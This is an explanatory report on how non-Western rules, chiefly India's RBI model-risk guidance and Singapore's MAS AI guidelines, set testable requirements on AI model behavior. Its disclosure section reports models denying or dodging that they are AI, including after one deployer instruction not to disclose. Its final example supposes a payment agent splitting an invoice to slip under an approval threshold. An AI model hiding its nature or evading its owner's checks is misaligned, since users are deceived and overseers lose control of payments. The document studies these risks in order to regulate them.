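# How Non-Western Regulation Sets Requirements for AI Model Behavior

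## What it means for a law to set requirements on a model's behavior

Some laws and regulators' rules apply directly to what an AI model produces, which includes text, images, speech and, increasingly, actions such as sending a message or making a payment. For example, a chatbot offered to the public in China must not generate text that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, and a bank in India should tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. Both are behavior requirements, meaning legal or supervisory demands that someone can check by looking at what a model outputs or does.

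Most comparisons of AI laws start from the European Union's AI Act of 2024. This report covers rules from India, Singapore, Brazil, China and a few other countries, including South Korea. Here, "non-Western" means "outside North America and Europe". The label is rough, because many people count Brazil as Western and its general AI bill, number 2338/2023, borrows from the EU. According to *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, an article in Internet Policy Review, the bill shares the Act's risk-based approach (heavier duties for riskier uses), a similar list of high-risk applications, and a ban on uses such as social scoring. The bill also guarantees rights to individuals, which is one reason the article rejects the common view of it as a European transplant.

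There is no shared non-Western philosophy of AI law. Like Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico have risk-based bills, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026). Andrew Eichen, an attorney at the firm ZwillGen, places South Korea's AI law, in force since January 22, 2026, in the same lineage.

### Six kinds of requirement

The requirements fall into six kinds, based on what the model has to do or avoid. Chinese and Indian rules provide an example of each.

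- Forbidden content: Article 4 of China's interim measures on generative AI, the *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, in force since August 2023, prohibits output that incites separatism, promotes terrorism or is pornographic.
- Required disclosure: providers of AI companions in China must inform users that they are dealing with AI and not with real people, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out.
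- Accuracy: banks should install controls against hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact, under the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, in its June 2026 draft.
- Fairness and explanation: the same draft has banks look for discriminatory outputs, and hold models that drive material decisions to a higher standard of explainability.
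- Handling of personal data: a companion service in China must not generate content that draws private information out of people.
- Limits on actions: Indian banks should be able to override, suspend or deactivate an AI model, with a kill switch among the means.

India's central bank issued its final guidance on December 3, 2026. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) confirms that the guidance keeps the draft's requirement that humans be able to intervene and switch systems off.

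Many of the same documents also contain process requirements, which apply to the organization and affect the model's outputs only indirectly. For example, an Indian bank needs a board-approved model risk framework. A Chinese AI companion service must file a safety assessment before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether someone with access only to the finished product could detect a violation. That person could catch a chatbot that claims to be human but could not discover a missing board approval. Quite a few rules fall in between. India's draft clause on hallucinations requires banks to install controls but sets no numerical limit on false statements, so counting them would not show whether a bank was in breach. On explainability, the bank even sets its own threshold. These clauses concern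 behavior, but they don't specify what level of performance complies.

### Who is bound, and how firmly

A developer trains a model and offers it to others. A deployer uses a model in its own product or decisions, as a bank does with a chatbot. South Korea's law distinguishes the two, but one company can be both. The law firm Shin & Kim gives the example of a business that builds a generative model and also uses it to provide loan screening. The law does not apply to people who only receive the service.

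India's central bank supervises financial firms, so its draft guidance applies to deployers. A bank is responsible for the outcomes of every model it uses, including any it buys. The guidance affects the developer, which may be overseas, through its contract with the bank. Under the draft, the bank should obtain enough technical documentation to validate the model, as well as audit rights for itself and its supervisor. If the developer discloses too little, the bank should limit the risk, for example by using the model less. A developer that wants Indian banks as customers therefore has a commercial reason to care about the guidance, even though it isn't bound by it.

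The law in India and elsewhere also has an older category, the intermediary, which is a service that carries or hosts content made by its users. A safe harbor protects intermediaries from liability for what users post, but they lose it if they neglect certain duties. Generative AI is hard to place in this category because the operator's own system writes the output. A social network with a built-in image generator is arguably both host and author. China's companion rules also cover another kind of go-between, the app store, which must verify a companion app's safety assessment and filing before listing it.

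How firmly a rule binds is a separate matter. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates the country's financial industry, has published an unusually clear classification of its own instruments, which the website AML-CFT reproduces. Acts of Parliament come first, then subsidiary legislation, then binding directions and notices, then guidelines, and further down circulars with no legal effect at all. Four rungs are enough for comparing countries:

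| Rung | What happens on a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Penalties set by law | South Korea's AI law |
| Binding direction or regulation | Orders, fines, sometimes prosecution | MAS notices; China's companion measures |
| Supervisory guidance | No penalty as such, but a worse standing with the supervisor | India's model-risk guidance; MAS guidelines |
| Voluntary standard | Nothing directly | Industry handbooks |

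South Korea has a statute that covers the whole economy, which CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) translates into English. In Singapore, the financial regulator, MAS, adopted supervisory guidelines on AI risk on October 7, 2026, with requirements that start in October 2027 and October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes a voluntary handbook on guardrails for generative AI that Singapore's banking association published in March 2026. Brazil's bill is not yet law. The Senate approved it unanimously in December 2024, but the lower house did not hold a vote planned for May 27, 2026, and in August TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation*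 (2026) reported no new date.

A rule's legal force is a poor guide to how much a company will change because of it. Fines under China's companion measures stop at RMB 200,000, about US$30,000, even where users have been physically harmed, so the greater threat is the power to shut the service down. Singapore's guidelines carry no fine, but MAS can count a bank's failure to observe them against it when assessing how risky the bank is. Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* notes that MAS may even require a bank to take an outsourced service back in-house. Banks tend to follow such guidelines because they deal with their supervisors for decades.

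### Where behavior is set

Suppose a company accepts that its model must behave in some way. It can make the change in four places.

Companies can implement a legal requirement on a model's behavior at four levels. The deepest is training, in which the developer rewards the wanted behavior until the model shows it by default in every product built on it. The second is standing instructions, often called the system prompt, which the model receives before each conversation and the user normally never sees. Developers write these for their own products, and deployers write them for theirs. The third is filters, which are separate programs that check the model's input or output and block or replace it. The fourth is the product around the model, with its labels, pop-ups, age checks and buttons to reach a human.

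The layers a company can use depend on its role. A bank that rents a model usually cannot retrain it, but it controls its own instructions, filters and screens. India's draft allows for this by saying that the controls on hallucinations may be "system-level controls or model design features". Some layers are also more durable than others. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, point out that a deployer can leave out an interface label, and that a phone call has no screen to put one on. They want the honest answer built into the model, through training or a filter that a deployer cannot easily remove.

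### From legal text to a test

Even a requirement to tell users they are talking to a machine, which looks like the easiest of these demands to check, can leave open what the model itself has to do. The Indian draft would have banks give users "appropriate disclosures and warnings" that they are interacting with an AI system, and China's companion measures call for "effective measures" to inform users of the same thing.

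South Korea requires companies to notify users in advance that a product runs on generative AI. Shin & Kim list the terms of use or the contract among the places where the notice may appear, so a company can comply by adding a clause there, without changing the model or the system around it. Users may not learn anything from such a clause.

On a more demanding reading, the model must give a straight answer when someone asks whether it is an AI, so somebody has to decide which questions count as asking. Gausen and colleagues distinguish questions about identity from questions about role. "Are you a human?" is about identity, and the only acceptable answer is that the system is an AI. "Are you my girlfriend?" is about a role, and a companion app may play along. This distinction protects role-play that users have chosen, but some questions fall between the two categories and are hard to classify.

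To collect test questions, *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 784 people in 49 countries a scenario and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. They answered in English, Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish and French. Only 31% of the queries asked directly. Others were questions like "Are you married?" or "Can we video call?", and 37% did not openly probe at all. The main results use only the direct questions, on the reasoning that a model that fails those fails a minimum standard.

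A disclosure test also needs a rule for grading answers. *RealityTest* has three grades: the model identifies itself as an AI, it dodges, or it claims to be human. Only the first counts as disclosure. An AI model did the grading, and its grades agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 305 answers. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) uses a looser rule, under which denying human experience can count as disclosure even if the model otherwise stays in character. A reply like "I never had a childhood" could pass under that rule but would probably count as a dodge in *RealityTest*. None of the statutes or guidelines mentioned so far specifies which rule a company should use.

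Across 17 text models, the share of direct questions that led to disclosure ranged from 8% to 92%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, while GPT-5.1 reached 86% and GPT-4o 13%. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so the ranking will go out of date sooner than the other findings. The wording of the question explained more of the variation in the text results (26%) than the choice of model did (18%), so a regulator who tries five phrasings may misjudge a product. Language explained only 1–3%, which makes such a rule easier to enforce in both Hindi and English.

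The deployer's instructions strongly affected whether models disclosed that they were AI. When the researchers added the sentence "Never say you are AI" for the three text models and three speech models that had disclosed most often, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from close to 90%, with no role assigned, to under 5%. If one sentence from a deployer can undo the developer's training, a law that binds only the developer will not secure disclosure, and India's choice to hold the bank responsible looks sensible for this requirement.

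To test a Mumbai bank's customer-service chatbot, built on a rented model, a tester could open the chat as a new customer and look for a notice before the first message. The tester could then send the benchmark's direct questions, in Hindi and English, to the finished product, with the bank's own instructions and filters in place, and grade the replies. But there is still no passing score. The *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), an early attempt to turn the EU's AI Act into benchmarks, had the same problem. It scored 12 language models but could not determine compliance from the scores without concrete standards.

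Whether the bank complies depends almost entirely on the required disclosure rate. If a visible notice is enough, the bank can use any of the 17 models, including one that discloses 8% of the time. But if the chatbot must disclose that it is an AI every time a customer asks, none of the models complies without added instructions. The bank could instruct the chatbot to answer such questions honestly. This would probably help a lot, given how well the opposite instruction works, but *RealityTest* does not test it.

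The requirements also depend on the setting in which a model is used. Of 356 reports of uncertainty collected from a British survey and from Reddit, 277 concerned customer service. China's companion measures expressly exclude customer service, but the country's older labeling rules still apply, so the Mumbai chatbot would have to pass a different test in Shanghai.

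## India's central bank: guidance on the models banks use

On June 24, 2026, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) published draft guidance on model risk, the risk that a model is wrong, goes out of date or is misused by staff. It took comments for a month and issued the final guidance on December 3. ThePrint (2026) counted eleven categories of firm in the draft's scope, from commercial banks to non-bank lenders and credit bureaus. This section calls them all "banks".

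The RBI counts almost anything that feeds a decision as a model. Its example is a spreadsheet that calculates loan prices. If the result sets the rate a borrower pays, the spreadsheet is a model and needs an entry in the bank's inventory, a risk rating and validation by someone who didn't build it. A chatbot that quotes loan terms clearly fits this definition, and the draft explicitly mentions "foundational" and "frontier" AI models.

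EconoTimes' report on the final guidance agrees with the June draft on every point it covers, including scope, accountability, independent validation and human oversight. The report doesn't mention explainability, hallucinations, bias, red-teaming, disclosure to customers or contract terms. On those points, the wording below comes from the draft, and the RBI may have changed it since. The paragraph numbers also come from the draft.

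### From credit models to every model

The RBI's older guidance on models was about lending. Chapter 3 of a 2002 note dealt with credit risk models, and the new guidance replaces that chapter. In August 2024, the RBI published a draft circular, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit* (2024), on the models banks use to select borrowers, score them and price their loans.

A year later, on August 13, 2025, the RBI published the report of its committee on a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence (FREE-AI). The committee, led by Pushpak Bhattacharyya, made 26 recommendations. According to Outlook Business' *RBI Panel Proposes 26-Point Framework to Build AI in Financial Sector*, many were meant to promote AI through shared public infrastructure, locally built models, an incentive fund and a sandbox for experiments. The committee also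 recommended that boards approve AI policies and that the depth of audits depend on risk. The 2026 guidance covers the controls but not the measures to promote AI.

In its consultation notice, RBI (2026) explained that it had extended the guidance beyond credit because banks now use models, including AI, across many kinds of business and decision. Several AI clauses still reflect the guidance's origins in lending. They deal with overfitting (when a model has memorized its training data and does badly on new cases) and spurious correlations. A bank can check a credit-scoring model for both, but it is much less clear what it should do about overfitting in a language model that someone else trained.

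### Guidance and directions

The RBI issues both directions and guidance, but only directions are binding. Section 35A of the Banking Regulation Act, 1949 requires commercial banks to comply with them, and section 47A lets the RBI fine banks that don't. A typical example is the RBI's draft *Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks – Governance) Second Amendment Directions* from the summer of 2026, which covers how banks organize risk management, compliance and internal audit. Guidance is looser. For example, when the RBI released a parallel draft on data governance, it described the contents as "broad regulatory expectations".

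The model-risk draft follows this pattern. It phrases nearly every duty as a "should", and if it conflicts with a direction, the direction prevails (paragraph 5). The exception is paragraph 8, which says a bank "is accountable" for the outcomes of all the models it uses.

A bank that never attacks its own chatbot to look for weaknesses has ignored guidance but broken no rule, though its supervisor may hold that against it. If the chatbot then misleads borrowers in a way that a direction forbids, the bank is in breach and can't pass the blame to the company that built the model. EconoTimes reports that the final text, like the draft, allows for further requirements on AI but sets no timetable.

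### The AI clauses, one by one

| Draft paragraph | What the bank should do | Testable on outputs? | Reported in the final text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54(1) | Set explainability thresholds | Partly | Unconfirmed |
| 54(2) | Control hallucinations | Yes, but with no pass mark | Unconfirmed |
| 54(3) | Assess fairness and correct bias | Yes, once someone picks a measure | Unconfirmed |
| 54(6) | Prevent unexplained variation under similar inputs | Yes | Unconfirmed |
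| 55 | Red-team the model | No | Unconfirmed |
| 59 | Disclose the AI and offer a human | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| 60 | Be able to override and shut down | Only with the bank's help | Yes |

The draft defines explainability as a model's ability to express the important factors behind its results in an understandable way. A tester can ask a chatbot why it turned down an application and judge whether the answer makes sense. Checking whether the answer is true is harder, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had no effect on the decision. One check is to change the stated factor, for example by raising a low income, then resubmit the application and see whether the outcome changes.

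Nobody can currently explain the outputs of a large language model fully, so banks that use one will depend on a fallback in the same paragraph of the guidance. It allows models that are not fully explainable if the bank adds other controls, such as corroborating outputs before use, validating the model more often and restricting what it does. Banks will probably use this fallback routinely for chatbots, though it would be the exception for older credit models.

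**Hallucinations.** Counting a model's false statements is usually slow because someone first has to establish the truth, but a bank can check answers against its own fee schedule and loan terms. For example, a tester can ask in fifty different ways what it costs to repay a loan early and compare each reply with the schedule. The clause applies above all to models that generate content and to uses in which the output reaches customers or drives decisions, and a loan chatbot falls into both categories.

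The draft tells banks to look for unfair treatment of "certain customer groups" but doesn't specify the groups or a measure of fairness. A tester can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or address. In India a surname can signal caste or religion, so a test set built around American categories could miss much of the relevant bias.

The choice of fairness measure can decide whether a model passes. Suppose 90 out of 100 applicants in one group would repay, and 80 out of 100 in another. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 90 and 80, so it would fail a test of equal approval rates. To pass, the bank could turn down ten reliable borrowers from the first group, which seems unfair to them. The draft lets each bank choose its own measure. Its suggested remedies include limiting the model's complexity during training and using fewer input variables.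 A bank can apply these two remedies to a credit-scoring model it trains itself, but it can apply neither to a foundation model it rents.

**Variation.** Outputs under similar inputs should not show "excessive or unexplained variation". A bank can easily test this by asking the same question a hundred times and comparing the answers. The wording will differ harmlessly because language models generate text partly at random, but the interest rate should stay the same. The word "similar" complicates the test. Phrasing had a large effect on the answers in *RealityTest*, so a bank that only repeats one phrasing may miss much of the problem. The draft suggests confidence scores and probability outputs as remedies, but these again suit a credit score better than a conversation.

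Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. The clause on red-teaming singles out generative models and those that deal with customers. It requires a process, so an outsider who breaks the chatbot in ten minutes has good reason to suspect that the bank skipped the exercise, but no proof. Paragraph 59 adds controls against prompt injection, an attack in which text in the model's input overrides the bank's instructions. These controls are easier to test.

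Under the draft, banks should tell users that they are dealing with AI, explain the system's limitations, and let customers switch to a person when they ask. Anyone can test the switch by asking for a person and timing the response. But the draft sets no time limit, so a callback three days later might count.

**Override and shutdown.** A bank's customers can't see its kill switch, so a supervisor would have to ask the bank to demonstrate it. With a rented model, the switch cuts only the bank's own connection and doesn't affect the developer's other customers. The RBI also wants reviews to take account of decision fatigue and automation bias, the tendency of people to accept what a machine proposes. According to EconoTimes, both are in the final text. They are sensible additions, because a loan officer who approves 300 AI recommendations a day provides only nominal oversight.

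### How the guidance reaches a foreign developer

The RBI has no authority over a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou that only sells a model to Indian banks, so its guidance works through the bank's accountability for outcomes (45). That accountability gives banks a reason to question their suppliers closely. *RBI Governor on AI Adoption* (राज, 2026) reports that Governor Sanjay Malhotra told a banking conference in August 2026 that final accountability for decisions lies with the bank and not the algorithm. In October, Deputy Governor Swaminathan J warned that outsourcing doesn't shift accountability away from lenders, according to *RBI Deputy Governor Says Growth Requires Stronger Financial Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026).

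The bank must then validate the model independently, even if the developer supplies a certificate (46). The final guidance keeps this requirement. Validation covers the model's inputs, the soundness of its design, its performance and its fit with the intended use. A bank can examine the performance and fit of a third-party foundation model by putting its own questions to it, but it depends on the developer's disclosures to assess the training data and design, so in practice validating a foreign foundation model will consist largely of testing its behavior.

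The contract governs disclosure. Under paragraph 48, the technical documentation should give a reasonable understanding of the model's design, configuration, assumptions and operation, and the contract should also provide for continuity and exit. Because the audit rights extend to the supervisor, the RBI could, with a company's signed consent, inspect a company it does not regulate.

A bank that limits its use of a secretive developer's model (51) might let the model summarize internal documents but not use it with loan applicants. The revenue lost through such limits is the developer's only loss. Technology firms had reason to follow the consultation. The Data Security Council of India's *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) told members, including technology firms, that they had an opportunity to shape the final framework.

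How much pressure this puts on a developer depends on the bank's bargaining power. A rural co-operative bank can't negotiate audit rights with one of the world's largest technology companies, so it must accept the standard terms or go without the model. But every bank in India now has the same reason to ask for the same clauses, and a developer could answer all of them with one standard addendum, which seems the most likely outcome for documentation. Audits by a foreign supervisor are a bigger concession, and some developers may give up the more sensitive business rather than agree to them.

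Paragraph 53 deals with dependence on a small number of providers. A bank should consider supply-chain risk, the limits of its own validation, and changes in a model's behavior or capabilities after "provider-driven updates". In September 2026 another deputy governor, Rohit Jain, warned that a shared dependence could cause many institutions to suffer a disruption or an error together (लारांश, 2026, *RBI fintech risks*).

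### A loan chatbot that changes overnight

Suppose a lender in Pune offers personal loans through a chatbot that runs on an American developer's foundation model, which the lender accesses over the internet. The chatbot answers questions in Marathi, Hindi and English, collects details of the applicant's income, which India's data-protection act governs separately, and explains the offer. The developer then replaces the model with a newer version, though the lender has changed nothing on its side.

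By Wednesday morning the lender is already out of line with the draft, because it learns about the model change too late to assess it first. Under paragraph 40, a documented impact assessment should come before any change to a model, and paragraph 46 applies the whole framework to third-party models.

The lender could have avoided this by staying on a dated version of the model, which developers often allow, at least for some months, or by negotiating advance notice and early access to the new version for testing. If it accepts automatic updates, paragraph 56 calls for a clear scope of what may change automatically, a strict justification and closer monitoring. Saying that the developer offers no alternative is a poor justification, though probably a common one.

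Suppose the lender did prepare a test, with 500 questions whose answers it knows from its own fee schedule. The old version gets 4 wrong, and the new one gets 15 wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur by chance only once or twice in a hundred tries, so the lender should take it seriously. With 50 questions, the same error rates would mean roughly zero wrong answers before the update and one or two after it, too small a difference for the lender to tell whether accuracy had changed. The draft doesn't specify how many questions such a test should have, though the number largely determines whether the lender would notice the change.

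The lender must then decide whether the change is material. It sets the criteria itself, but once a change meets them, validation and approval start again (42). The final guidance confirms that the board's risk committee must approve high-risk models. The chatbot could still count as high-risk even if the lender argues that it only explains offers that a separate system calculates. Under paragraph 20, a low score on one factor, such as complexity, should not dilute a high score on another, and a wrong explanation of a loan can do a borrower real harm.

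In the meantime, people are still applying for loans. The lender can suspend the chatbot and have staff answer the chats, which is the kind of fallback meant in paragraph 43, or return to the old version if the developer still offers it. The validation report should reach the committee within three months of the validation, but the developer may well have updated the model again by then.

### The American guidance of April 2026

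US regulators took the opposite approach when they revised their own guidance two months before the RBI's draft. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on April 17 with letter SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving," according to the OCC's bulletin (OCC, 2026).

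Apart from their treatment of AI, the two documents differ in scope and legal force. The American guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, while the Indian draft has no such threshold. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the American changes include a narrower definition of a model and streamlined expectations for validating vendors' models. Under the Indian draft, a loan spreadsheet can count as a model, and vendors' models get extra oversight. The documents differ most in legal force. Under the Federal Reserve's text, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", and the Indian draft contains no such promise. Guidance matters mostly because supervisors can criticize banks that don't follow it, so the American agencies gave up much of their leverage even over the models they did include.

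The exclusion has some merit. Principles for statistical models fit chatbots badly, as the RBI's clauses on overfitting show, and a regulator that waits may write better principles. The drawback is that banks were already using the technology. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), criticized the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, on their own.

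The gap has since narrowed. After an executive order of October 2026 renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners, mainly for generative and agentic systems. Its sixteen components include human oversight, vendor risk and testing. The wording is cautious. A bank's controls "could" become more intense as the consequences of a failure increase, and banks need not define a separate appetite for this kind of risk. Still, examiners at large American banks now have a list of questions to ask about the banks' chatbots, and many of them resemble the RBI's.

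### How much the banks decide for themselves

A critic could object that the RBI's guidance leaves too much to banks' judgment. Each bank decides how explainable a model must be, what controls on hallucinations are appropriate, when variation is excessive, and which changes are material. If two banks ran the same chatbot with the same error rate, one might suspend it while the other kept using it, and both would be following the guidance.

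The RBI can reasonably defend not setting a single error limit. The same text applies to the State Bank of India and to a rural co-operative bank, and a limit that suited one would be absurd for the other. Any figure would also soon be out of date. The draft has banks document their reasons for each approval so that an examiner can read them, and a supervisor that sees every bank's thresholds can put pressure on banks whose thresholds are lax.

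The final text, as EconoTimes reports it, supports the critic more than it supports the RBI. Its firm requirements are that banks review risk ratings annually, get committee approval for high-risk models and have models independently validated regardless of what the vendor has certified. These all concern process, and none sets a figure for how a model should behave. A bank can therefore know that it has followed the procedure without knowing whether its chatbot is good enough. The RBI could narrow this gap without choosing a number itself, by publishing the range of thresholds that banks set.

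### AI agents

The other objection is that the guidance does not address AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as making a payment. The word "agent" does not appear in the draft. Its definition of a model ends with "results" that people or processes then use, which fits a credit-scoring model well but an agent that moves money poorly.

Several clauses nonetheless apply to a bank's own agents. When a bank rates an AI model's risk, it should consider how much autonomy it gives to the model's outputs (52). It should also control the model's connections to other systems (58), and the override and shutdown clause covers automated decisions. The OCC's framework explains the reasoning about autonomy more explicitly, noting that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents. A bank that applied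 paragraph 52 carefully would reach the same conclusion. But the draft has no specific requirements for agents, such as spending limits, rules on which actions need a person's approval, or logs of what the agent did. Singapore's financial regulator addresses agents directly in its guidelines.

EconoTimes' report on the final guidance doesn't mention agents either, but the RBI is aware of them. In a speech published on December 7, four days after the guidance, Swaminathan J asked whether a customer who has an AI assistant analyze monthly spending has also authorized it to make a purchase or move funds. According to IANS's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026), he also asked how a bank's monitoring could distinguish a payment the customer wanted from one an agent made with the customer's genuine credentials. The guidance can't settle this case, even if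 read broadly, because it covers the models a bank uses, and here the agent belongs to the customer.

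## Singapore's financial regulator: guidelines on AI risk and limits on AI agents

Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, has started work on the case Swaminathan J described, in which a customer's own AI agent moves the customer's money. Its proposals on agents are not yet binding. For now, MAS supervisors will use its more general Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, issued on October 7, 2026.

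The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations. Firms should oversee AI risk with clear accountability, manage it throughout a system's life, and manage the risks of third-party AI. They should do so in proportion to the risk, so a small insurance broker can do much less than a large bank. The board and senior management are responsible for oversight. According to Tan (2026), in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*, they should set the firm's policies, procedures and risk appetite, meaning how much AI risk it will accept.

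CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a firm is accountable for the AI in the services it delivers even when another company developed, operates or provides that AI. For example, an insurer that sends photos of damaged cars to a vendor's AI assessment service still has to account for a wrong estimate. India's guidance places the same responsibility on banks.

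The timetable is the clearest change since the draft of November 2025. The draft gave firms a single 12-month transition period, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS proposes comprehensive AI risk management guidelines*. In the final version, the sections on oversight and risk-management systems apply from October 7, 2027. Firms have until October 7, 2028, to meet the sections on life-cycle controls and on capabilities, such as having enough skilled staff.

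Most of the behavior requirements are in the life-cycle controls, which come last. In the draft, these controls covered fairness, explainability, human oversight, testing and monitoring, among other things. The order makes sense because a bank must list and rate its risks before it can match controls to them. But a bank could have a complete inventory of its chatbots in early 2028 while MAS's expectations on how to test them were still months away.

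### How the rating of a use changes what the model must do

Under the draft guidelines, a firm rates each use of AI by its impact on customers and the firm, the complexity of the technology, and how heavily the firm relies on the output. MAS calls this rating a risk materiality assessment. *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (Sanganeria, 2026) explains that firms that had not built AI into their business processes needed only basic policies under the draft. The final guidelines keep the principle of proportionality, though MAS may have adjusted the details.

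Suppose a bank rents one foundation model and uses it for two products. One summarizes research reports for staff, and the other recommends investment funds to customers.

| | Internal summarizer | Customer adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of a mistake | An analyst misunderstands a report | A customer puts savings into an unsuitable fund |
| Complexity | High | High |
| Reliance | Low, since the analyst has the original | High, since the customer may act on the answer alone |
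| Likely rating | Low or medium | High |

Complexity is the same in both columns because both products use the same model, but reliance differs. Suppose each product produces 1,000 outputs a day and makes a serious mistake in 2% of them, or 20. If analysts catch three quarters of the mistakes in the summaries, 5 get through. All 20 of the adviser's mistakes reach customers because nobody checks its answers first. The adviser would need an error rate of 0.5% to let through as few mistakes as the summarizer, and each of its mistakes would probably still do more harm.

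A bank could reasonably deploy the summarizer after modest testing if each summary linked to its source passages. The adviser would need to ask about a customer's income, goals and tolerance for losses before recommending anything, recommend only products the bank has approved, give its reasons, and pass difficult cases to a person. The bank would also want to test whether the adviser treats similar customers alike. MAS doesn't prescribe this list, and another bank could draw up a different one. The firmest requirement for the adviser comes from an older law, the Financial Advisers Act, which requires a reasonable basis for recommending an investment product, whether or not AI is involved.

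Because the rating applies to how a model is used, a developer can't sell a model that complies with the guidelines regardless of its use. The rating can also go out of date without any change to the software. If loan officers began to approve applications after reading only the summaries, the summarizer would need a higher rating and stricter controls, and the bank would find out only by checking how its staff work.

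### Handbooks for the details

Two voluntary handbooks from March 2026 give firms more detail. MAS published one of them as part of the toolkit from Project MindForge, which it runs with the industry. According to Digital Policy Alert, the consortium behind the toolkit has 24 members, including banks, insurers and capital-market firms. TechNode Global reports that the handbook's four sections follow the structure of the draft guidelines. A supplement describes what individual firms learned from using AI.

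The Association of Banks in Singapore published the other, the *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking*, four days later. Guardrails are controls that keep a system's behavior within limits, such as a filter that blocks a reply containing another customer's account number. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, the two publications together include an Excel tool that sorts controls by life-cycle stage and a case study on summarizing documents.

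Both handbooks are voluntary, but supervisors may still take them into account. If a bank's chatbot has no output filter, an MAS examiner can ask why the bank ignored its own industry association's advice. Both handbooks predate the final guidelines, so firms can't assume that following them is enough to meet the guidelines.

### Checking each action an agent takes

The broadest voluntary document on AI agents is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026 for all sectors. Its four parts say that organizations should assess risks in advance and limit what an agent can access, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. The framework recommends human approval at significant points, for example before an irreversible action.

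In July 2026, MAS and a group of banks and technology firms proposed safeguards more specific to finance in a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). "Runtime" means while the agent is working. The paper covers agents that act on their own, for example by starting payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit, according to Fintech News Singapore. It addresses how to authorize an agent's actions, when to bring in a human, and what to record about each decision, according to WongPartnership's *MAS publishes industry white paper on safeguards for AI agents*.

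Firms usually control a model by testing it before launch and monitoring it afterwards. This works less well for agents because they can act faster than people can intervene. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* gives this speed as the reason for real-time safeguards. For example, an agent that passed a test by handling 99% of payments correctly would, at the same rate, get 100 out of 10,000 payments wrong, and a monthly review would find the errors only after the money was gone.

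SAFR places checkpoints between the agent's decision and its effect. The agent proposes an action, and the system compares the proposal with the agent's mandate (what it has permission to do) and with the firm's policies and risk limits. The system can then allow the action or send it to a person for review. It records the decision before the action takes effect, so the firm has evidence if the result is wrong.

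These checks limit what the agent can do without changing the underlying model, so banks can add them to a model they rent. If the agent misreads an invoice or an attacker takes it over, it may still propose a bad payment, but the checkpoint can stop it.

### A payment agent with a spending limit

Suppose a furniture importer in Singapore lets its bank's AI agent pay suppliers. The owner sets the following mandate:

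- The agent may pay invoices from 12 listed suppliers, into the accounts on file.
- It may pay up to S$2,000 at a time on its own. Between S$2,000 and S$5,000 the owner must confirm, and larger payments are off limits.
- Any change to a supplier's bank account also goes to the owner.
- Total spending may not exceed S$10,000 a week, and the mandate expires on March 31.

In one week the agent proposes six payments.

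| Day | Proposed payment | Result | Total for the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | S$1,800 to a listed supplier | Paid | S$1,800 |
| Tuesday | S$4,200 to a listed supplier | Paid after the owner confirms | S$6,000 |
| Wednesday | S$1,900 to a listed supplier's "new" account | Owner calls the supplier, learns the invoice is fake and rejects it | S$6,000 |
| Thursday | S$1,900 each to two other suppliers | Both paid | S$9,800 |
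| Friday | S$600 to a listed supplier | Refused, because the total would reach S$10,400 | S$9,800 |

A fixed limit can delay legitimate payments. Friday's was probably fine, and a supplier now has to wait. But the owner knows the agent can't lose more than S$10,000 in a week, whatever goes wrong.

The mandate has a gap, though. If an invoice for S$8,000 arrives at the start of a week, the agent could pay it without the owner's knowledge by splitting it into five payments of S$1,600. Each is below the S$2,000 threshold, and together they stay within the weekly limit. A strong push to get invoices paid could lead the agent to do this, even without bad intentions. One remedy is to apply the threshold to each supplier's total for the week. The owner would then have to confirm the second payment, which would bring that total to S$3,200.

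For each proposal, the bank should record the invoice, the version of the mandate in force, the result of every check and the name of anyone who approved it. If the supplier later disputes Wednesday's rejection, the bank can show what happened.

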